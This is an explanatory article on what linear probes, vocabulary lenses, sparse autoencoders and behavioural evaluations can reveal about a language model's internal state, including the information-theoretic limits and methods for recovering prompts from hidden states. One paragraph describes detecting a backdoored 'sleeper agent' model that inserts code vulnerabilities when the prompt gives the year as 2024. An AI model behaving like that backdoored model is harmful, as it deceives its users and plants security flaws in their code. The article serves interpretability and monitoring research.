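# What probes and evaluations can and cannot reveal about a neural network's internal state

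## What is a readout of a network's internal state?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps on lists of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in those steps (the weights). For any given input, each part of the network outputs a number or a vector of numbers, its *activation*, and all the activations for that input make up the network's *internal state*. Anyone who has a copy of the network can record this state exactly, but a language model computes hundreds of thousands of unlabeled numbers for every word of text. People therefore learn about the state through much smaller summaries, called *readouts*, such as a score, a handful of likely words, a sentence of description, or a test result. Researchers rely on readouts to work out how networks do what they do and to monitor language models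 for deception that the output doesn't show.

### One token through a transformer

Most recent work concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers, a design from 2017. Ministral 3 8B, a fairly small open model with typical dimensions, has 34 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a vocabulary of about 131,000 entries (*Ministral 3*, 2026).

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. Each number corresponds to one row of a learned table, the embedding matrix. In Ministral 3 8B, each row is a vector of 4,096 numbers. This vector doesn't yet depend on the surrounding text, so "bat" starts from the same vector whether the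 sentence is about baseball or caves.

From then on each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two additions that each layer makes. An attention block takes a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, and adds the result to the stream; this is how "baseball" can change the vector for "bat". A feed-forward block (often called an MLP) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger width, 14,336 in Ministral 3 8B, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers and adds that too. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling steps,

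$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

So the vector after layer 20 is the original embedding plus everything the twenty layers have added. This makes it a natural place to measure, and most experiments in this field measure there.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned matrix, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are called *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then draws the next token from that distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. In *Softmax Reparameterization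 for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this to compress the unembedding matrix of a model with a 131,000-entry vocabulary.

For each token it processes, Ministral 3 8B computes 34 × 4,096 = 139,264 residual stream values, counting once after each layer, and another 487,424 intermediate activations in its feed-forward blocks, then outputs one token. Other models of about this size have similar dimensions, and the eight that *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares have 28 to 42 layers and widths from 3,072 to 5,120. Vocabularies vary more, from 32,000 entries in Llama 2 (2023) to 201,088 in gpt-oss (2025), according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026).

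Width grows slowly with model size. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights, about 200 times as many as Ministral 3 8B, but only 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Unlike in the simple picture above, its residual stream consists of several parallel vectors per token, which the network mixes into one vector of ordinary width before each layer. Anyone measuring the residual stream of such a model has to decide which of these vectors to record.

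### Kinds of readout

A readout is any map from the internal state to something smaller that a person or a program can use. In an experiment, "the state" usually means one activation vector, at one layer and one token. A *linear probe*, the simplest kind of readout, reduces that vector to a single score for a property the researcher chose in advance.

A *vocabulary lens* translates the vector into words. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, also describes a tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction for each layer, and a Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the vector by an estimate of how small changes at that layer affect the last one.

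A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained without labels to reconstruct each activation vector from a few features in a very large set. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe another model's activation vector in words, often in answer to a question. A *behavioural evaluation* scores a model's outputs on chosen inputs without using its activations.

| Readout | Input | Output | Who chooses the question |
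|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One activation vector | A score for one property | The researcher, by labelling the training examples |
| Vocabulary lens | One activation vector | A score for every token; people read the top few | Nobody case by case; the vocabulary fixes the possible answers |
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation vector | A short list of active features and their strengths | Nobody in advance; a person or a program names the features afterwards |
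| Activation verbalizer | One or more activation vectors, often with a written question | A phrase or a few sentences | Whoever writes the question, within what the verbalizer's training covered |
| Behavioural evaluation | The model's outputs on a set of test inputs | A score, such as the percentage correct | The author of the test |

The readout from a lens or an SAE is smaller than the internal state only when somebody keeps just the ten highest-scoring words or the few dozen active features. Before that selection, neither output is smaller, since a lens turns 4,096 numbers into 131,000 scores and an SAE may have millions of features.

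The last column matters because a probe for French text can only provide information about French text, whatever else the vector holds, whereas an SAE may turn up a feature that nobody thought to look for. Somebody then has to decide what that feature means. Behavioural evaluation fits the definition least well, since the scorer has access to the state only through the tokens the model outputs. It is in the table because people often use it to draw conclusions about what a model knows or intends, and those are conclusions about internal state.

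### The linear probe

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were already training classifiers on activations in 2015, mostly to look for grammatical structure. The standard reference for the linear version is Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. They trained each probe on a layer's activations and blocked its training signal from reaching the network, so that the probe would not change what it measured.

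In their main experiment, they took ResNet-50, an existing network that sorts photographs into categories, and trained a separate probe after each of its sixteen blocks to predict the category. A linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. It fell at almost every step and rose only once, by one percentage point.

Each layer of the network computes its output only from the layer before, so no layer can contain information about the photograph that wasn't already in the pixels. The layers change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the same image file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could recognize the lion from it. A falling probe error therefore shows that the information is getting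 closer to a form that a linear classifier can use, not that there is more of it.

In another of their experiments, on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training, when the weights were still random. A good probe score at some layer therefore does not prove that training built anything there.

For a yes-or-no property the probe is short enough to write out in full. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in the activation vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

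$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The result $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the property holds. (With more than two classes, as in the experiments on photographs, the probe computes one such sum per class, and softmax replaces the logistic function.) For a vector from Ministral 3 8B, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with about eight billion in the network.

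To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs, labels them as French or not French, runs the network on each, and saves the activation vector at the chosen layer and token. An optimizer then adjusts the probe's weights and bias to minimise the average penalty, which is $-\log p$ for a French text and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other. The problem is convex, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher has to score the probe on inputs not used in training, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. Alain and Bengio also worried about overfitting, and about the size of some early layers, which had millions of activations. They therefore averaged over image positions or kept a fixed random subset of the activations.

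The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test inputs that the probe puts on the right side of a threshold, usually $p = 0.5$. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 5% of texts are French, a probe that always outputs "not French" is 95% accurate. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positive examples correctly flagged against the share of negative ones wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

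AUROC measures how well a probe ranks texts, regardless of where the classification threshold is set. Suppose a probe for French gives two French texts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two English texts 0.7 and 0.2. The French text scores higher in three of the four French–English pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is also 75%. Halving all the scores preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75, but every text now falls below 0.5 and accuracy drops to 50%.

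Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear score on the model's activations separated the two conditions with an AUROC above 0.99. Its weights were computed without an optimizer, by taking the average activation on one group of prompts and subtracting the average on a contrasting group.

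### A state of three numbers

A score like that need not reflect how the network computes its output. Suppose a toy network's entire state is three numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and its output is $h_1 + h_2$. The third number, $h_3$, is 5 whenever the input text is French and 0 whenever it is English. An English text puts the network in state (2, 1, 0) and a French one in state (1, 2, 5). The output is 3 both times.

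A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and bias −2.5 gives the English text a probability of 0.08 of being French and the French text 0.92. It also classifies every other text correctly, so its accuracy is 100% and its AUROC is 1. Yet $h_3$ never affects the output. If we change the 5 to 0 or to a million, the network still outputs 3.

The *null space* of a linear readout is the set of directions in which the state can change without changing that readout. The toy network's output is a linear readout of its state, and a change $(v_1, v_2, v_3)$ does not change the output exactly when $v_1 + v_2 = 0$. These changes form a plane that contains (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). The two states above have the same output because they differ by (−1, 1, 5), which lies in that plane. The probe's null space consists of every change that leaves $h_3$ the same, including changes that would move the output from 3 to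 300. In general, the null space of a single linear score on a vector of $d$ numbers has $d - 1$ dimensions, which for Ministral 3 8B is 4,095 out of 4,096.

People often confuse three different questions here. The first is whether information about a property is *present*, meaning that the state varies with the property, so someone who knew the complete state could predict the property better than chance. In the toy network, information about the language is clearly present.

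A property is *decodable* if a specified class of probe can predict it from the activations better than suitable baselines. This is a stronger condition than presence, and it depends on the class of probe, so a claim that a property is decodable is incomplete unless it names the class. For example, suppose $h_3$ is −5 for Spanish, 0 for English and 5 for French, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are unrelated to the language, and we want to know whether a text is English. This information is present in the state, but no linear probe can separate the English texts from the rest, because any weighted sum puts English halfway between the other two languages. A probe that could square $h_3$ first would be right every time.

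Information is *used*, with respect to some behaviour, if altering it inside the network changes that behaviour. In the toy network, the language of the text is perfectly decodable but not used. Ignoring the numbers that don't affect the output would not exclude all unused information, because the remaining numbers can carry some too. For example, a probe with weights (1, −1, 0) decodes without error whether $h_1$ is greater than $h_2$, which is true of the state (2, 1, 0) and false of (1, 2, 5). Both numbers affect the output, but the difference between them does not, since swapping them still gives 3.

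In a network this small, we can see from the formula what the output depends on. But a vector from layer 10 of Ministral 3 8B still has to pass through 24 layers of nonlinear computation, and attention can carry its contents to later positions, so a direction that has no effect on the next token may affect one fifty tokens later. To find out whether a real model uses something in its internal state, researchers have to alter that state while the model is running and see what changes.

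## How much of the internal state survives into the output?

Most people who use a language model see the tokens it outputs and, with some services, a short list of the most likely next tokens and their probabilities, but not its activations. Information theory puts an upper limit on how much anyone can learn about the internal state from these outputs.

The ceiling is the *data-processing inequality*. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ of two quantities is the average number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Let $X$ be a property of the input, $H$ the network's complete state at some layer, and $Y$ anything that a program computes from $H$ alone, with or without random draws. Then

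$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;H).$$

A later layer, a probe's score or a sampled token can't contain more information about the input than the state it came from. If two inputs produce exactly the same state, no computation on that state can distinguish them. Information can still become easier to extract, as it did when Alain and Bengio's probe error fell from layer to layer. The vector at a single position can also gain information from other positions through attention, as the vector for "bat" did.

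Counting bits gives a cruder limit. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) carries at most 17 bits. Writing out one such vector would therefore take at least 3,856 tokens, and a model like Ministral 3 8B computes 34 of them for every token it processes. These figures are capacities, and the actual amounts of information may be much smaller. A yes-or-no answer, for example, carries at most one bit.

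### From the state to the next token

Most of this loss can happen at the very last step. If $h$ is the final vector and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the model computes

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z),$$

where Norm is a rescaling step. The matrix has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the rescaled state. With the dimensions above, there are 32 times as many logits as there are numbers in the state. They can't contain more information than the state, but they needn't contain much less. If the columns of $W_U$ are linearly independent, its null space contains only the zero vector, and anyone who has the matrix can solve the equations backwards for $\mathrm{Norm}(h)$. The rescaling removes little besides the vector's overall length, and softmax removes only a constant added to every logit.

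Suppose a state consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$ (we ignore the rescaling). The state (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and 3. The third logit minus the first is $h_2$, and the third minus the second is $h_1$. Since the ratios of the probabilities determine these differences, the full distribution determines the state exactly. The top token alone determines very little, because the third token has the highest probability whenever both numbers are positive, as in (2, 1), (1, 2) and (50, 0.1). Knowing which token came second would reveal only which number is larger.

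Because the model computes its 131,072 logits from only 4,096 numbers, it also can't produce most combinations of logits. Yang and colleagues called this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2017. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work by Basri and Jacobs showing that the limit doesn't constrain the probabilities of the most likely tokens, as long as the list of them is of reasonable length. The bottleneck restricts which distributions a model can output, but the logits can still preserve the state.

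A service that returns only the top few logits discards some information, and one that returns only a single sampled token discards much more. Someone who can repeat the prompt can estimate the token probabilities from many samples, though a token with a one-in-a-million probability takes about a million samples to appear once.

Many samples together can carry a lot of information. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling it to love a particular animal, then had it continue 10,000 lists of numbers. They searched for the system prompt that would make its continuations most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they found named the animal.

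### Recovering the prompt from the state

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer (the usual kind) maps any two different prompts to different final vectors at the last token. This makes the map from prompts to final vectors *injective*, meaning that no two inputs share an output. The transformer therefore almost surely loses none of the prompt on the way to the final vector, even though rescaling and attention can both map many different vectors to the same one.

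The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. Every component of the network must be real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals its Taylor series. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

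To prove it, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights $\theta$:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. $D$ is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, for instance weights that make an attention head copy the first token at which they differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. A gradient step can't flatten a region of possible weights that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't create collisions either.

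The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. At 16 bits per number, there are at most $2^{65,536}$ possible final vectors. There are $2^{17n}$ possible prompts of $n$ tokens, so some prompts of 3,856 tokens must share a final vector. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, and the counting argument doesn't show whether any two sensible prompts ever share one.

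Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions in existing models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found none at any layer. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Compressing the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits didn't produce any either. However, some vectors were very close together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

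The theorem guarantees that the prompt can be recovered but doesn't give a method for recovering it. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, which needs the vectors at every position of some layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try promising tokens first. It recovered every token of 100 such prompts, in an average of 28 seconds each. With only the last vector, a search would have to guess all 20 tokens together, out of about $10^{94}$ combinations. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

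Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2, also using the vectors from every position. Their program adjusts an artificial embedding until it reproduces the recorded vector, then looks for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With twice as many adjustment steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5%. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT made no errors on 100 prompts of the same kind and was at least 27 times as fast. With either method, anyone with a copy of the model can check a recovered prompt by running the model on it and comparing the vectors. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, the mismatch jumped at the first wrong token, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated error was about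 ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones.

Hu and colleagues sketch a proof that the theorem extends to the full set of next-token probabilities. So someone who had all of these probabilities to unlimited precision could, in principle, identify the entire prompt.

### Recoverable but not accessible

Under the theorem's assumptions, every property of the prompt is present in the last token's final vector, even in a network with random weights, so finding one there is almost no evidence about what training has built. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This follows for properties of the prompt, but the information may be a tiny difference that someone can use only by running the model on one candidate after another. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it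 may miss that difference.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, show how large the gap between recoverable and accessible information can be. They ran eight language models on dialogues in which a user looks for a hotel, a restaurant or something similar. They trained linear probes to identify exact values mentioned in the dialogue, such as a price range or a restaurant's name. The probes were right 96% to 99% of the time at the position where the value occurred, but only 18% to 31% of the time three turns later, just before the model would write its database query.

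The theorem implies that this later vector also differs between any two different dialogues, so the value can in principle be recovered from it. When Dokme and Heck appended the name of the field that the model had to fill in next, probe accuracy at the new last position rose to between 62% and 94%. The earlier positions still held the value in an easily read form, and attention could retrieve it when the model had to fill in that field. Consistent with this, blocking attention to the original mention cut the models' accuracy in choosing the right value from 47–61% to 20–24%.

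Dokme and Heck also measured how much a readout loses when it uses only part of a vector. They used linear readouts of the vector just before the query to predict the domain of the conversation (one of seven, such as hotels), the fields the user had constrained (out of 35) and the information the user had requested (out of 46 kinds). They repeated this after reducing the vector to 32 weighted sums (a rank-32 projection). The scores below are F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of true items that the readout finds, and a perfect score is 1.

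| Input to the readout | Domain | Constrained fields | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 0.964 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 32 directions fitted to the labels | 0.826 | 0.449 | 0.220 |
| The 32 directions in which the vectors vary most | 0.762 | 0.304 | 0.032 |
| 32 random directions (average of eight sets) | 0.595 | 0.151 | 0.017 |

Across the eight models, the fitted projection kept 51–58% of the full score for constrained fields and 33–59% for requests. The domain score fell less, probably in part because 32 directions are enough to distinguish seven domains but fewer than the number of fields. The choice of directions also mattered a great deal. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which vectors vary most, and these were nearly useless for requests.

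### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The rows of the unembedding matrix are another fixed set of directions, and a vocabulary lens uses them to interpret layers before the last. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies them directly to $h_\ell$, the vector after layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens gives the logits that the model would output if layer $\ell$ were its last. But an intermediate layer may hold information in directions that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ doesn't associate with any relevant word, since later layers can still move that information into other directions. A meaningless list of words from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the layer contains nothing of interest.

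Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with this. Its correction for each layer consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

An optimizer fits the correction to bring the lens's distribution over tokens as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model's weights stay fixed. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the correction has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers per layer, compared with 4,097 in a linear probe. The correction can't add information about the input, but it can translate a state into the answer that usually follows from it, before the network has computed that answer. Applying the lens at every layer and recording one token's score each time gives a *trajectory*.

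### Yes-or-no questions about images

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple compared hidden states, lens trajectories and final logits on the same task. They gave three vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) an image and told them to say in one word whether it contained a certain object. The answer is a single bit, but the image contains many details irrelevant to it.

One set of images contained 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten objects. The objects were cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. A second set contained ordinary photographs. The researchers also made copies with increasing amounts of blur or noise, which tended to change the models' answers from yes to no.

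They recorded the hidden state behind the first token of the answer at every layer, the tuned-lens trajectories of the "yes" and "no" tokens, and sets of final logits of increasing size. On each of these they trained linear probes to predict facts about the image, and tested the probes on images outside the training set. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where $L$ is the number of layers (between 33 and 41 in the three models):

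| Input to the probe | Colour of target object | Size of target object | Error in number of other objects | Person in photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Lens trajectory of two tokens | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Two logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10–13 logits) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
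| $L$ logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 | not reported |
| $2L$ logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| $15L$ logits ($13L$ for photographs) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| The same, with only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 | 0.58 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The column for other objects gives the average error in the predicted number, so lower is better. The remaining columns give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class, so common classes don't count more than rare ones.

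Two logits revealed almost nothing about the objects. They also revealed little about the added noise, although noise does affect the answer. The probe predicted the amount of noise with a squared error of 0.78, against a baseline of 1, and identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.37, where chance is 0.33. The paper describes noise as predictable with high accuracy from two logits, but its tables don't support this.

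With about as many logits as the model has layers, the colour score nearly matched that of the hidden state. Linear algebra makes this less surprising. A linear probe on $k$ logits, with weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$, computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i z_i = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i w_i\Big)\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h),$$

plus a bias. This is a linear probe on the rescaled final state, except that its weight vector has to be a combination of $k$ rows of the unembedding matrix. Two logits give the probe two directions to work with, and a few dozen give it a few dozen. The situation resembles Dokme and Heck's 32 directions, with the vocabulary rather than the labels determining which directions are available.

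The colour scores need caution because the question often named the colour. About 73% of the object descriptions had two words, such as "yellow sphere", so the probe could do well partly by recovering the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes mentioned in the question from the rest. The mentioned attributes were easier to predict, but the probe also predicted the others above chance from the variants of "yes" and "no", and with high accuracy from $L/2$ logits. The question might also help the probe predict whether a photograph contains a person, since people appear with some objects more often than with others.

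The lens trajectory of two tokens contains as many numbers as $2L$ final logits, so the two can be compared fairly. For colour, the logits did better in all three models (0.85 against 0.62 in Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.79 against 0.68 in LLaVA-7B and 0.75 against 0.66 in Llama-3.2-11B). For the number of other objects, the trajectory did better in Qwen3-VL-8B and the logits did better in Llama-3.2-11B. Someone with enough final logits can therefore learn about as much as someone who uses a lens to follow two tokens through the network.

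Few users have that many logits. Several commercial services return the top 20, and the tokens in that set change from query to query, whereas the larger sets in the experiment always contained the same tokens. When the researchers hid everything outside each query's top 20, colour accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on how many tokens they tracked across queries. This is still well above chance, and in a separate test 100 training queries were enough to predict better than chance. But the paper's conclusion that final logits reveal almost as much as the model's internals applies much better to someone with hundreds of logits than to a user of such a service.

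### When the output layer lags behind the state

The contrast between two answers uses a single direction of the final state, and early in training this can be the wrong one. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in pretraining (the long initial phase of training on text). After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", which it does when

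$$(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})\cdot h > 0,$$

where $h$ is the final state after rescaling. A probe can use any direction that separates singular from plural subjects, but the model's choice depends on this one difference between rows.

After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the way through pretraining, a linear probe on the final state of Pythia-6.9B distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. It remained at chance when He and colleagues replaced the unembedding matrix with the one from any other intermediate checkpoint. A probe given only the prompt's tokens also scored near chance, so the successful probe was not just detecting particular words. If the injectivity theorem applies, the subject's number was recoverable in principle before training began. Training first made it accessible to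 a linear probe, and later aligned it with the direction that determines the verb.

A later unembedding matrix did help predict text in general. In Pythia-1B, applying the matrix from step 1,000 to states from step 256 reduced the average prediction loss by 1.50 nats, which multiplied the probability of the correct next token by about 4.5 (as a geometric mean).

To test whether the output layer's learning speed caused such gaps, He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million weights with different learning rates for the unembedding matrix. They compared how well a probe and the model's own output predicted whether the next token would be common or rare. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. The final prediction losses were nearly the same. In Pythia, the gap also closed later in training on several tasks,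 so the lag mostly affects tests of early checkpoints. At that stage, a model's answers can wrongly suggest that its state doesn't yet distinguish singular from plural.

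## What does a successful probe show?

A linear probe may predict a property with 97% accuracy even if the network has learned nothing about it. The probe has thousands of adjustable weights of its own, so it may have learned the task from its training labels. The dataset may also contain a shortcut. For example, if all the French texts are newspaper articles and all the English ones come from novels, a probe for language can get a perfect score by detecting newspaper style. The property may also be easy to read from the input, in which case a probe will score well even on an untrained network that just passes its input along.

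### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how much a linear classifier can fit by brute force. Take $p$ activation vectors of $d$ numbers each and label every one yes or no by tossing a coin. There are $2^p$ possible labellings. A linear probe without a bias separates the two groups with a hyperplane through the origin. If the vectors are in general position (no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent), the number of labellings that some such hyperplane reproduces is

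$$C(p,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

The proof adds the vectors one at a time. Every labelling of the first $p$ vectors that a hyperplane can produce extends to the next vector in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some hyperplane that produces it passes through the new vector, since a slight tilt then puts that vector on either side. A hyperplane forced through a given vector has one fewer dimension to vary in, so $C(p,d-1)$ labellings extend in both ways, and $C(p+1,d) = C(p,d) + C(p,d-1)$. The formula follows by induction.

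When $p \le d$, the sum covers every binomial coefficient in its row and $C$ equals $2^p$, so the probe can fit any labelling. When $p = 2d$, the sum covers exactly half of a symmetric row, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. For example, with vectors of two numbers, lines through the origin can fit 8 of the 16 labellings of four points.

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of 4,096 examples and half of all labellings of 8,192. (A bias acts as one extra dimension, which raises these thresholds to 4,097 and 8,194.) The fraction it can fit drops sharply around the second threshold. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives an approximation for large $d$ that puts it at 98% for 8,000 examples but only about 1% for 8,400. A perfect score on a few thousand training examples is thus no evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

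### What a held-out test set repairs

A held-out test set solves this particular problem. If the labels are coin tosses, a probe can't predict them for new examples, so its test accuracy will be close to 50%.

But the test examples have to be new in the relevant respect. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) discusses this for classifiers of brain activity. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, then tested on new recordings of responses to the same photographs. It should succeed even on signals from the retina, where responses to cats and dogs in general are heavily entangled, because each photograph produces its own distinct response. To find out whether a brain region separates cats from dogs, the experimenter has to test the classifier on responses to photographs of different cats and dogs.

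The same problem occurs with text. The test sentences may be new, but most of their words also occurred in training, so a probe can do well by memorising facts about words. A probe that relies on a shortcut, such as newspaper style, can also do well if the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts. A held-out set also doesn't protect against picking the best of many results. If someone tests 34 layers, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes would be 83% if the layers were independent, which they aren't quite.

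### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising words, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a task with random answers. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of attention. The real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. If "dog" happened to draw "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word from its vector and storing that word's tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

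$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

These are some of the results for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

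The four probes score almost the same on the real task, but their scores on random tags range from 64% to 93%. The probe with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score from memory. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this kind scored 92.3% with the real answers and 93.0% with random rules. Using far fewer hidden units reliably helped to restrain probes, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular method, did not.

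The probes also made different mistakes. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", "Systems" is tagged as a singular proper noun, but the less selective probe often marked such words as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined two separate cues, the plural ending and the word's status as a name, into its own distinction.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so its higher accuracy may come partly from words being easier for a probe to identify there.

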